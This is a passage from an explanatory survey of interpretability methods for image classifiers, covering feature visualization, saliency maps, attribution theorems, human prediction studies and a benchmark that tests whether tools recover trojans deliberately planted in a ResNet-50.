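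*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) blends images to look for different routes to high similarity. The researchers made a few changes to a white canvas until an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, rated it as very similar to a target, though it didn't look like the target to people. When they gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply and recovered only once the photograph dominated. They take this as a sign that the encoder can reach high similarity in two distinct ways. The drop alone is weaker evidence than the comparison of inner units, since a blend of two ordinary photographs might also lose similarity halfway.

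### Exploration, confirmation and combined evidence

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations for exploration but not for confirmation. A goose visualization full of long necks, for example, suggests the hypothesis that the unit responds to necks. Confirming it requires a test that the hypothesis could fail, such as covering the necks in photographs of geese, covering other areas of the same size for comparison, and measuring how far the goose logit falls. Further visualizations with the same method can't test the hypothesis, because the same prior may produce necks again.

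In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), researchers used a model's predictions to synthesise images for five visual regions, then scanned people's brains as they viewed the images. The images evoked consistent responses across people. The experiment tests the model's predictions for these images, but not the descriptions of what the images contain. The paper calls those descriptions qualitative and suggests measuring image features instead.

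Someone with access to a network can also change its visualizations while barely affecting its accuracy on natural images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against relying on visualizations to audit a model that someone else trained. They suggest combining them with other methods, including photographs that activate the unit, but warn that these can mislead too.

Defenders of feature visualization had already argued for such combinations. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) label inner units with visualizations, then estimate how much each unit contributes to the output for a particular photograph. They do this by multiplying the unit's activation by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user can see that units whose visualizations show floppy ears were active and supported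 the classification.

The visualization only has to be a good label for the unit. It doesn't have to predict the unit's response to every image, because the network computes the response to a given photograph directly. To check the labels, Olah and colleagues avoided generator priors, synthesised diverse images and examined a range of examples that activate each unit. Many units of GoogLeNet seemed to have a clear meaning, but others responded to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. They argue that a unit can be useful as a "floppy ear" detector even if it isn't flawless.

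Their case is compatible with the theorems, which rule out a guarantee for all functions but not a label that researchers have checked for one unit. The low similarity that Geirhos and colleagues found in Inception-V1, the same network, doesn't refute it either, because they tested pictures of class units, not inner units. But a combination is useful only to the extent that it can expose a wrong label. The contribution calculation can't, since it gives the same number whatever picture is paired with the unit. Examples from across the activation range can expose a wrong label because they show what else activates the unit. If the unit labelled "floppy ear" is moderately active on many photographs without ears, the label is wrong or incomplete, however convincing the picture at the maximum is.

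## Several saliency maps for one prediction, and one map for several

A class visualization depends on which of many inputs a search reaches. A saliency map avoids this source of non-uniqueness because it starts from a given input. But the method still has to divide one output among the parts of that input, and there are several defensible ways to do that.

The unit that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has an activation of 1 at the input (1, 1). Most ways of weighting the two features need a reference input, or baseline, that stands for the absence of a feature. Here the reference is (0, 0), where the activation is 0.

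| Calculation | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | Does the output fall without this feature? |
| Insertion | 1 | 1 | Is this feature enough on its own? |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | What does this feature add on average, over all orders of restoring the features? |
| Gradient, as software computes it | 0 | 1 | How fast does the output rise with this feature? |

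Deletion sets one feature to its reference value. Since $\max(0, 1)$ is still 1, both weights are 0, and someone who saw only these weights might conclude that the unit ignores its inputs. Insertion starts from the reference and restores one feature, which is enough to raise the activation to 1.

Shapley values come from game theory. For a set $S$ of restored features, let $v(S)$ be the activation when all other features have their reference values, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the single-reference value function. The weight of $x_1$ is then

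$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The feature restored first gets all the credit, and each feature is first in half of the orders. SHAP, a widely used method, approximates Shapley values for trained models.

The gradient has no single value at (1, 1), because raising $x_1$ raises the activation and lowering it changes nothing. Software still returns a gradient there, and for a network that adds $x_2$ to the larger of $x_1 - x_2$ and zero, the usual convention gives all the weight to $x_2$. Swapping the features in that network leaves the function unchanged but gives all the weight to $x_1$.

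Deletion, insertion and Shapley values all give correct weights. If the features are readings from two sensors, deletion shows that one sensor can fail without changing the output, and insertion shows that one sensor would be enough to produce it. Shapley values don't directly show either of these facts.

### The choice of reference input

Integrated gradients, another common method, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies it by the difference between them:

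$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

For the max unit, a reference of (0, 0.1) keeps $x_2$ larger than $x_1$ until the end of the line, so $x_2$ gets a weight of 0.9 and $x_1$ gets 0. A reference of (0.1, 0) swaps the weights. Both Shapley values are 0.45 with either reference, so some methods are more sensitive to the reference than others.

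Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, designed a test in which the encoding of the images changes and the predictions do not. They add a constant $m$ to every image and adjust the bias $b$ of each first-layer neuron to compensate:

$$w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b$$

The two networks have the same activations, predictions and gradients. Kindermans and colleagues therefore argue that a reliable method should give the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

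Gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel value by its gradient, fails this test even for the four-pixel classifier. If we subtract 255 from every pixel, so that black becomes −255 and white becomes 0, and raise the dog bias from 3.2 to 1,252.7, the dog logit stays at 437.9.

| Pixel | Original value | Weight | Shifted value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | 84.0 | −199 | −298.5 |
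| Second | 231 | 300.3 | −24 | −31.2 |
| Third | 24 | 50.4 | −231 | −485.1 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | −253 | 0 |

The second pixel has by far the largest weight in magnitude in the original encoding, and the third pixel does in the shifted encoding, where its weight is negative.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network for MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two versions, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference did not. Integrated gradients with a black reference also gave identical maps, because black is the lowest pixel value in the data and so shifts with the images. But when the researchers added a checkered pattern instead of a uniform shift, the black reference failed too, and the pattern appeared in the maps.

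They also chose a hand-drawn cat as the target map and calculated the input shift that would produce it. For gradient times input on one chosen image, shifting each pixel $x_j$ by $\hat s_j/g_j - x_j$ produces the desired weight $\hat s_j$ wherever the gradient $g_j$ isn't zero. The network's predictions stay the same.

It's debatable whether failing this test is a fault in the method. Zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so an all-zero reference compares the digit with a different image in each case, and a different comparison should give different weights. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, makes a similar objection and reports that shifting the reference along with the images restored the original map, except when the shift was cross-shaped. According to the formula, any shift should cancel out if it applies equally to $x$ and $x'$ and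 the biases compensate for it, so a detail of the experiment may explain the exception.

Researchers also use blurred images, random noise and the average training image as references. Tan proposes using the input that makes the softmax probabilities as even as possible, found by gradient ascent. But many inputs can meet this condition. In the three-input classifier with logits $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2 + x_3$, the probabilities are even whenever $x_1 = x_3$, so (0, 0, 0) and (30, 60, 30) both qualify as references. For the input (40, 60, 30), integrated gradients on the logit of class A gives weights of 40, 60 and 0 with the first reference, and 10, 0 and 0 with the second.

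### Several regions that each suffice

If a photograph shows two geese, either one may be enough for the network to classify it as "goose". A saliency map that highlights both doesn't show whether one goose is enough or both are required. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes listing the alternatives as sufficient input subsets. Each is a minimal set of features whose values lead to the same decision when all other features are missing.

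The method uses backward selection, which removes features step by step while trying to keep the score high. It can return several sets that don't overlap. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) restates the conditions for such a collection $S_1, \dots, S_N$. If $\tau$ is the threshold for the decision and $x_S$ is the input with everything outside $S$ masked, they are

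- $f(x_{S_n}) \ge \tau$ for every set
- no smaller set inside any $S_n$ reaches $\tau$
- $f(x_R) < \tau$, where $R$ contains all features outside the collection

For the max unit with a threshold of 1, the collection consists of $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. A unit that computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$ has only one sufficient set at (1, 1), which is $\{x_1, x_2\}$. The collection therefore distinguishes a unit for which either feature is enough from one that needs both.

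The collection isn't always unique. Suppose a unit returns the second largest of three features, and all three are 1. Any two of them suffice, but any two pairs overlap, so a collection can contain only one pair, and there are three equally valid collections. Someone who sees $\{x_1, x_2\}$ might wrongly conclude that $x_3$ doesn't matter. The result also depends on how one masks the missing features, which again requires a reference. A person may not recognise anything in a sufficient set, since the definition depends only on the network's score.

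Allowing the sets to overlap would give a more complete explanation but a longer list. Shitole and others have proposed structured attention graphs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes these as combining several saliency maps into one graph. The graph shows different minimal changes to an image that would change the output.

### Disagreement between methods

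People who use these methods often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Almost all thought the numerical weights from different methods could not be compared directly. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature counted for or against the prediction. One data scientist had seen two explanations of a loan denial that gave bankruptcy opposite signs.

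Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top $k$:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists. In the four-pixel classifier, the gradient for "dog" orders the pixels 3, 1, 2, 4 from highest to lowest. Gradient times input, in the original encoding, orders them 2, 1, 3, 4. The top two lists share only pixel 1, which is second in both, so feature agreement and rank agreement are both 0.5. The top three lists contain the same pixels, but only pixel 1 has the same position, so feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 1/3.

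"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, across different kinds of model and data. Sarpong and Commey give the median rank correlation in that study as below 0.5. In an online study with 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses showed that the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

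Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Both rankings of the four pixels are right, since one reflects sensitivity and the other contribution. A data scientist can't use a method's ranking safely without knowing which of these the method measures.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give more similar explanations of them. This may be useful for new models, but it produces a different model, so the agreement doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right. Methods can also agree on a misleading ranking.

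Retraining a model can also change how a single method ranks its features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, or carry largely the same information. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal throughout the data, and one training run produces the model $f = x_1$ while another produces $f = x_2$. The models make the same predictions on all the data, but a faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one and $x_2$ first for the other, so it changes between runs. A ranking that stays the same is either wrong about one of the models or leaves the two features unranked. Leaving them unranked is often the most informative choice, because it shows that the data don't determine which feature a model will use.

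### Different functions and classes with one map

Different functions can also produce the same saliency map. At $(1, 1)$ with the reference $(0, 0)$, the functions $\max(x_1, x_2)$, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ all have an activation of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2 for each input.

| Function | Activation after removing one feature | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
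| Minimum | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether losing a feature would leave the activation unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero.

Two classes can also share a map, because the map of Simonyan and colleagues uses the absolute value of the gradient. In a classifier with logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$, this map is (1, 0) for both classes, although a higher $x_1$ is evidence for the first class and against the second. Keeping the signs makes the two maps different, but they would look almost the same if $10x_2$ were added to both logits. The signed gradients would then be (1, 10) and (−1, 10), while the probabilities would not change.

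### Maps for networks with random weights

A map might even look the same for a trained network and one that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and recomputing the maps for the same images. In one version they randomised progressively more layers, starting from the output, and in another they randomised each layer separately. They used Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing.

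They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at each non-linear function on the way back. Its maps stayed practically the same however many layers were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained model. After training on shuffled labels, its maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit.

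The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison included the sign of the weights in the maps. The maps still resembled the originals after several layers were randomized, both by eye and by the rank correlation of absolute weights, but the correlation of signed weights fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The similarity comes from multiplying by the input. Most pixels in an MNIST image are zero, so their products are zero for any gradient, and the shape of the digit remains visible.

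*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods that don't modify gradients during backpropagation produce different maps when the weights are randomized. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, randomizing the last layer was enough to bring the rank correlation between the original and new maps close to zero.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of task could explain the failure of guided backpropagation. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do the same. The two maps can then be similar even if the method depends on the weights.

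They therefore built tasks in which the relevant part of the image was known and an untrained network would respond to other parts as well. In one, they pasted together pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. In the examples they show, maps from both plain gradients and guided backpropagation concentrated on the relevant photograph for the trained network and covered both photographs for the random one. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so its failure on the original tasks, where its maps couldn't be used to tell a trained network from a random one, doesn't rule out the method in general.

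*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomization. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between maps, depends on their covariance. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, so they count as very different. A method that returned fresh noise each time would therefore get one of the best possible scores, even though its maps contained no information about the network. Ranking this way also favours plain gradients, which are noisy in deep networks.

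A network can also keep part of its behaviour when some of its weights are randomised, in which case a good map should keep part of its structure. In a ResNet, skip connections copy activations past a layer, so randomising that layer leaves the copies intact. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with their original values.

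Even without skip connections, strong activations below the random layers tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives two equally large groups of inputs with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. The probability that both groups contribute positively and the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%, by a theorem in the paper.

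Binder and colleagues compared the ranking with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they blurred the most highly weighted regions and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients. The researchers acknowledge that this test also has weaknesses, since other ways of altering a region would give other results, and partly blurred images are unlike the training data. They recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check of whether a map depends on the weights.

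### What an attribution can't guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether the weights from an attribution method let a user predict what happens when a feature changes slightly. Their main theorem is about methods with two properties. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the reference inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

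Here $\mu$ is the distribution of reference inputs, which may contain only one input. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the weight it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem also requires that the feature can vary around its current value and that some reference values lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. In addition, the possible models must include functions that combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

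Now suppose the user has to choose between two hypotheses, such as that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when it is true, both for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only the weights,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

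Tossing a coin gives one half for each, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

For example, if a model has a single feature, with reference 0 and input 1, completeness fixes that feature's weight at $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever values $f$ takes in between.

| Function | Weight | Near $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Rising |
| Rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 | 1 | Falling |
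| Falls from 1 to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, then rises to 1 | 0 | Rising |

So a positive weight doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a weight of zero doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. The functions in the top and bottom rows are identical from $x = 0.5$ upwards, yet their weights differ.

Like the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues on feature visualization, this is a worst-case result. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages. Take $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the reference inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the weight is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. They have opposite signs whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which is the case for 31% of these models. (The paper gives a general range of 25% to 50% without requiring the references to average zero. Without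 such a condition, the share can be much smaller.)

The researchers also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then used the weights to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice. The image results are weaker evidence about how people use saliency maps, because the researchers tested single pixels and most readers look at larger regions.

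The theorem leaves several options open. Plain gradients aren't complete, and they reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. If the model is linear, all the methods the paper considers recover its behaviour.

A user can also change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than a rate $L$, and somewhere within a distance $\delta$ it departs from its original value by at least $\varepsilon$. It must then differ from that value over a stretch of about $2\varepsilon/L$, so $n$ random queries detect the change with a probability of

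$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries detect it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to reach a detection rate above 90%.

### Stating the question first

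One reply to these results is that a saliency map is meaningful once what it measures is fully specified. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that studies should report them. They list five choices: what the absence of a feature means, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing a quantity back through the network. A study also has to name the output being explained, since a logit, a probability and a difference between two logits can have different maps. With all of this fixed, and any random sampling repeated exactly, two people who compute the map for the same network should get the same map.

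Specifying precisely what a map measures resolves the apparent conflict at the start, because deletion, insertion and Shapley values measure different things. It also explains why the shifted encoding changed the maps. But a precisely specified map may still not suit the user's purpose. The Shapley values for the maximum and the minimum are fully specified and identical, so a user who needs to know whether one feature could fail has to run a deletion test. SHAP and integrated gradients meet the two requirements in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, but meeting them doesn't answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then looking for a method that addresses it directly.

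Every saliency map describes an existing input, whatever the method or reference. Anyone with that input and access to the model can cover a region and measure the effect, so the map mainly saves time by suggesting which regions to try. It can't show how the model treats a kind of input that nobody has collected. For example, a classifier may contain a trojan, which is a planted association between a trigger in the input and an output. The trigger might be a small sticker that makes the classifier label any image "goose". If none of the test images contain the sticker, no saliency map of those images can highlight it. Feature synthesis could in principle construct the sticker, because its search isn't restricted to existing images.

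## Testing interpretability tools when more than one answer is right

Suppose a classifier contains a trojan that makes it label images with a small red sticker as "goose". A researcher who doesn't know about the sticker runs a feature synthesis method for the "goose" class and gets a pattern of fine stripes. When she pastes the stripes into a photograph of a bus, the label changes to "goose", as it would with the sticker, although nobody planted the stripes.

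Whether a tool succeeds depends on the standard used to judge it. It meets the standard of prediction if it helps a person predict what the model does with new inputs, the standard of recovery if it reveals a cause that the testers know is there, and the standard of elicitation if it finds any input that produces the behaviour. Testers can expose a faulty tool by randomising the network's weights or by comparing the inner activations that synthesised images produce with those that photographs produce, but a tool that passes these checks may still fail all three standards.

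A tool can meet one standard and fail another, as in a hypothetical test on 100 new photographs without geese. Twenty of them show the sticker, and all twenty were taken in front of a brick wall that appears in no other photograph. One other photograph contains fine stripes. The classifier labels these 21 "goose" and the other 79 something else. Three tools each report something different, and for each tool the researcher predicts "goose" for every photograph that contains what the tool reported.

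| Reported by the tool | Correct predictions | Is the planted cause | Produces "goose" when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 80 | No | Yes |
| Sticker | 99 | Yes | Yes |
| Brick wall | 99 | No | No |

The stripes meet the standard of elicitation but not recovery. They also barely help with prediction, because someone who never predicts "goose" is right 79 times. A person can predict as well from the brick wall as from the sticker, but only until someone photographs a sticker elsewhere. A tool can also achieve recovery without elicitation. For example, it may return a blurred red disc that lets a person recognise the sticker but has no effect on the classifier.

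### Predicting which photograph activates a unit more

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict the activations of units inside GoogLeNet. For each unit, participants saw nine reference images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The references were either synthetic images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline.

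Ten people took part in the main experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references they were close to chance, which is 50%. If a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

so 82% corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of the trials, and 92% to knowing it in 84%. With photographs, participants were also more confident and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster.

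The gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, as in many publications, they scored about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. Scores were also not significantly higher for units the researchers had picked because their visualizations looked clear, which suggests that published examples aren't much more informative than typical ones.

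Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural inputs. The reply is sound if the aim is prediction, but it doesn't show that participants understood what drives the unit. Suppose a unit responds to floppy ears. Its top photographs will all show dogs, and so will the strongly activating test image. A participant can match dog with dog and choose correctly without noticing the ears, much as the brick wall gave correct predictions.

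Participants also only have to order inputs by activation. The functions $x$ and $x^9$ put every pair of inputs between 0 and 1 in the same order, so a participant could answer every question correctly without knowing which function a unit computes. This partly explains how people can do well in these experiments even though Geirhos and colleagues proved that two extreme images can't guarantee a good estimate of the activation itself.

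Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task online with nine models and 767 units. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people scored close to 80% on all of them when given photographs as references. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs in the study, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old.

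Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every model on which the researchers tested both. Adversarial training substantially raised the score for synthetic images of a ResNet-50, which agrees with Tausani and colleagues' finding that people recognise class visualizations from adversarially trained networks better. Photographs were still far more helpful for that network.

Comparing synthetic images across models is difficult because researchers tuned the method mainly on GoogLeNet. To make the comparison fairer, Zimmermann and colleagues stopped each search at a comparable level of activation and adjusted the weight of the diversity term for each model. They couldn't revisit every setting, so a low score may still mean that the method works poorly on that network. They made no synthetic images for vision transformers because they found no method they considered justified.

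The main scores in both studies are for the easiest questions, which paired a test image from the top of the unit's response range with one from the bottom. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme pairs, accuracy dropped sharply. A score of 80% on extreme pairs is therefore an upper limit on how well people can use these references to predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

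A test that changes the image can show whether someone knows that a unit responds to a dog's ears rather than to the whole dog. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to ears should choose the copy with visible ears.

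Defenders of synthetic images expected them to do well here. Photographs of dogs nearly always contain both ears and faces, whereas activation maximisation should keep only what the unit responds to. Fifty crowd workers took the test with each of five sets of references:

- With nine synthetic images they scored 67%.
- With nine photographs, with a mixture of the two, or with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region, they scored between 66% and 67%.
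- With no references at all they scored 60%.

The references therefore helped a little, but synthetic images did not show their supposed advantage. The participants probably weren't careless, because the two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

A test of this kind needs a condition without the tool, because participants scored 60% even without references. People can guess that the main object in a photograph matters more than the background. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63% without any information about the unit. If the researchers had compared the 67% only with the 50% expected from random answers, they would have made the contribution of the synthetic images look more than twice as large as it was.

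The test is also limited because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what drives a unit, or cover two relevant things at once. Participants did better when the two copies differed more in activation, so some errors came from pairs that were nearly tied. The result also covers only one network and one visualization method. Fel and colleagues, and later Görgün and colleagues, used similar tasks for class units and got better results with newer methods than with the Fourier method.

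Saliency maps don't reliably help people predict a network's behaviour either. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt describe two experiments from before 2021. In one, the maps did not improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about images. In the other, the maps only slightly improved people's predictions for new images.

### Planting twelve causes and looking for them

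Testing whether a tool recovers what units really respond to requires knowing the answer beforehand, which the earlier experiments did not. The simplest way to know it is to plant the cause deliberately. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its training images or their labels.

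| Type of trojan | Triggers | Trigger works on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: a small picture pasted into the image | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style: the whole image redrawn with a certain texture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural feature: an object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans each work on only one class of image. For example, a strawberry pasted into a photograph of a red wolf makes the network classify the photograph as "goose". Planting the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

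Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods. They gave each method images that contained a patch and measured how well its saliency map correlated with the patch's position. They used an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, as a baseline. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image after another and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were modestly better than the baseline on average.

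This is a poor result for tools that were given images containing the trigger, but the measure is stricter than it looks because it treats every pixel of the patch as equally important. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes, a map that highlights only the eyes correctly shows what the network uses but still correlates imperfectly with the full patch.

The synthesis methods had to work without any image of the trigger. There were seven existing methods and two new ones:

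- TABOR, a method designed to detect trojans, looks for a pattern that produces the target class when added to images, with penalties on its size.
- Feature visualization, in four versions, maximises either the target class's logit or inner neurons that contribute to it. It describes the image either by waves or by the weights of a small network that draws it (a CPPN).
- The adversarial patch method searches over the pixels of a patch that should work in many photographs and positions.
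- The generator patch method does the same, but searches over the code of an image generator. The paper calls the results robust feature-level adversaries.
- The two new methods, a fine-tuned generator and a search for natural patches called SNAFUE, both build on the generator patch method.

For each trojan and method, the researchers made 100 pictures and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. One hundred people per method then saw these pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. Averaging the published scores by type of trojan gives this table:

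| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualization of inner neurons, waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Visualization of the class, waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Visualization of inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Visualization of the class, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
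| Generator patch | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Pictures from all nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The generator patch method did best overall. The two class visualisation methods maximise the same logit of the same network, but one scored 37% and the other 12%. They were meant to differ only in their parametrisation, which is how they represent an image, so that choice largely determined whether people could find the trigger.

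The ranking also depends on which trojans the researchers planted. The three methods that use a generator or natural images did well on apples and very well on sandwiches, which their priors favour, even though these triggers worked on fewer than half of the new images. They did no better than guessing on styles, even though style triggers worked on nearly all images. These methods look for a patch, whereas a style changes the whole picture. On a benchmark of style trojans alone, TABOR would have come first. With only 12 trojans, small differences such as that between 42% and 39% are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

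Showing people the pictures from all nine methods gave the highest average accuracy, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues conclude that users should combine tools, because each has its own prior. But the combined pictures didn't beat the best single method for any individual trojan. For the smiley, 97% of people were right with the CPPN visualizations of the class and 70% with everything together, so the additional pictures distracted some of them. The combination came first on average only because no single method did well on every trojan. If users had known which method to trust for each trojan, they would have averaged about 72%, but the pictures don't show which method to trust.

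To make the test cheaper, the researchers had CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, answer the same questions. Its average confidence in the right answer never exceeded 21% for any method. People did better and more consistently, so a low score from an automatic judge like CLIP can mean that it failed to recognise a trigger the picture does show.

Casper and colleagues also turned the benchmark into a competition, with prizes and four more natural-feature trojans whose triggers they kept secret. Every synthesis method has settings to choose, and someone who knows that the trigger is a fork can adjust them until a fork appears, just as a researcher who hopes for a face can select the most face-like image. When the trigger is secret, entrants can choose settings only by criteria they could also use to look for an unknown fault.

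### One patch or a distribution of patches

The fine-tuned generator responds directly to the problem that many inputs produce the same output. The generator patch method returns one patch per search. Leaving out its penalties, one can write its objective as

$$\max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\left[\log P_c\big(x \oplus \tau(G_\theta(y))\big)\right]$$

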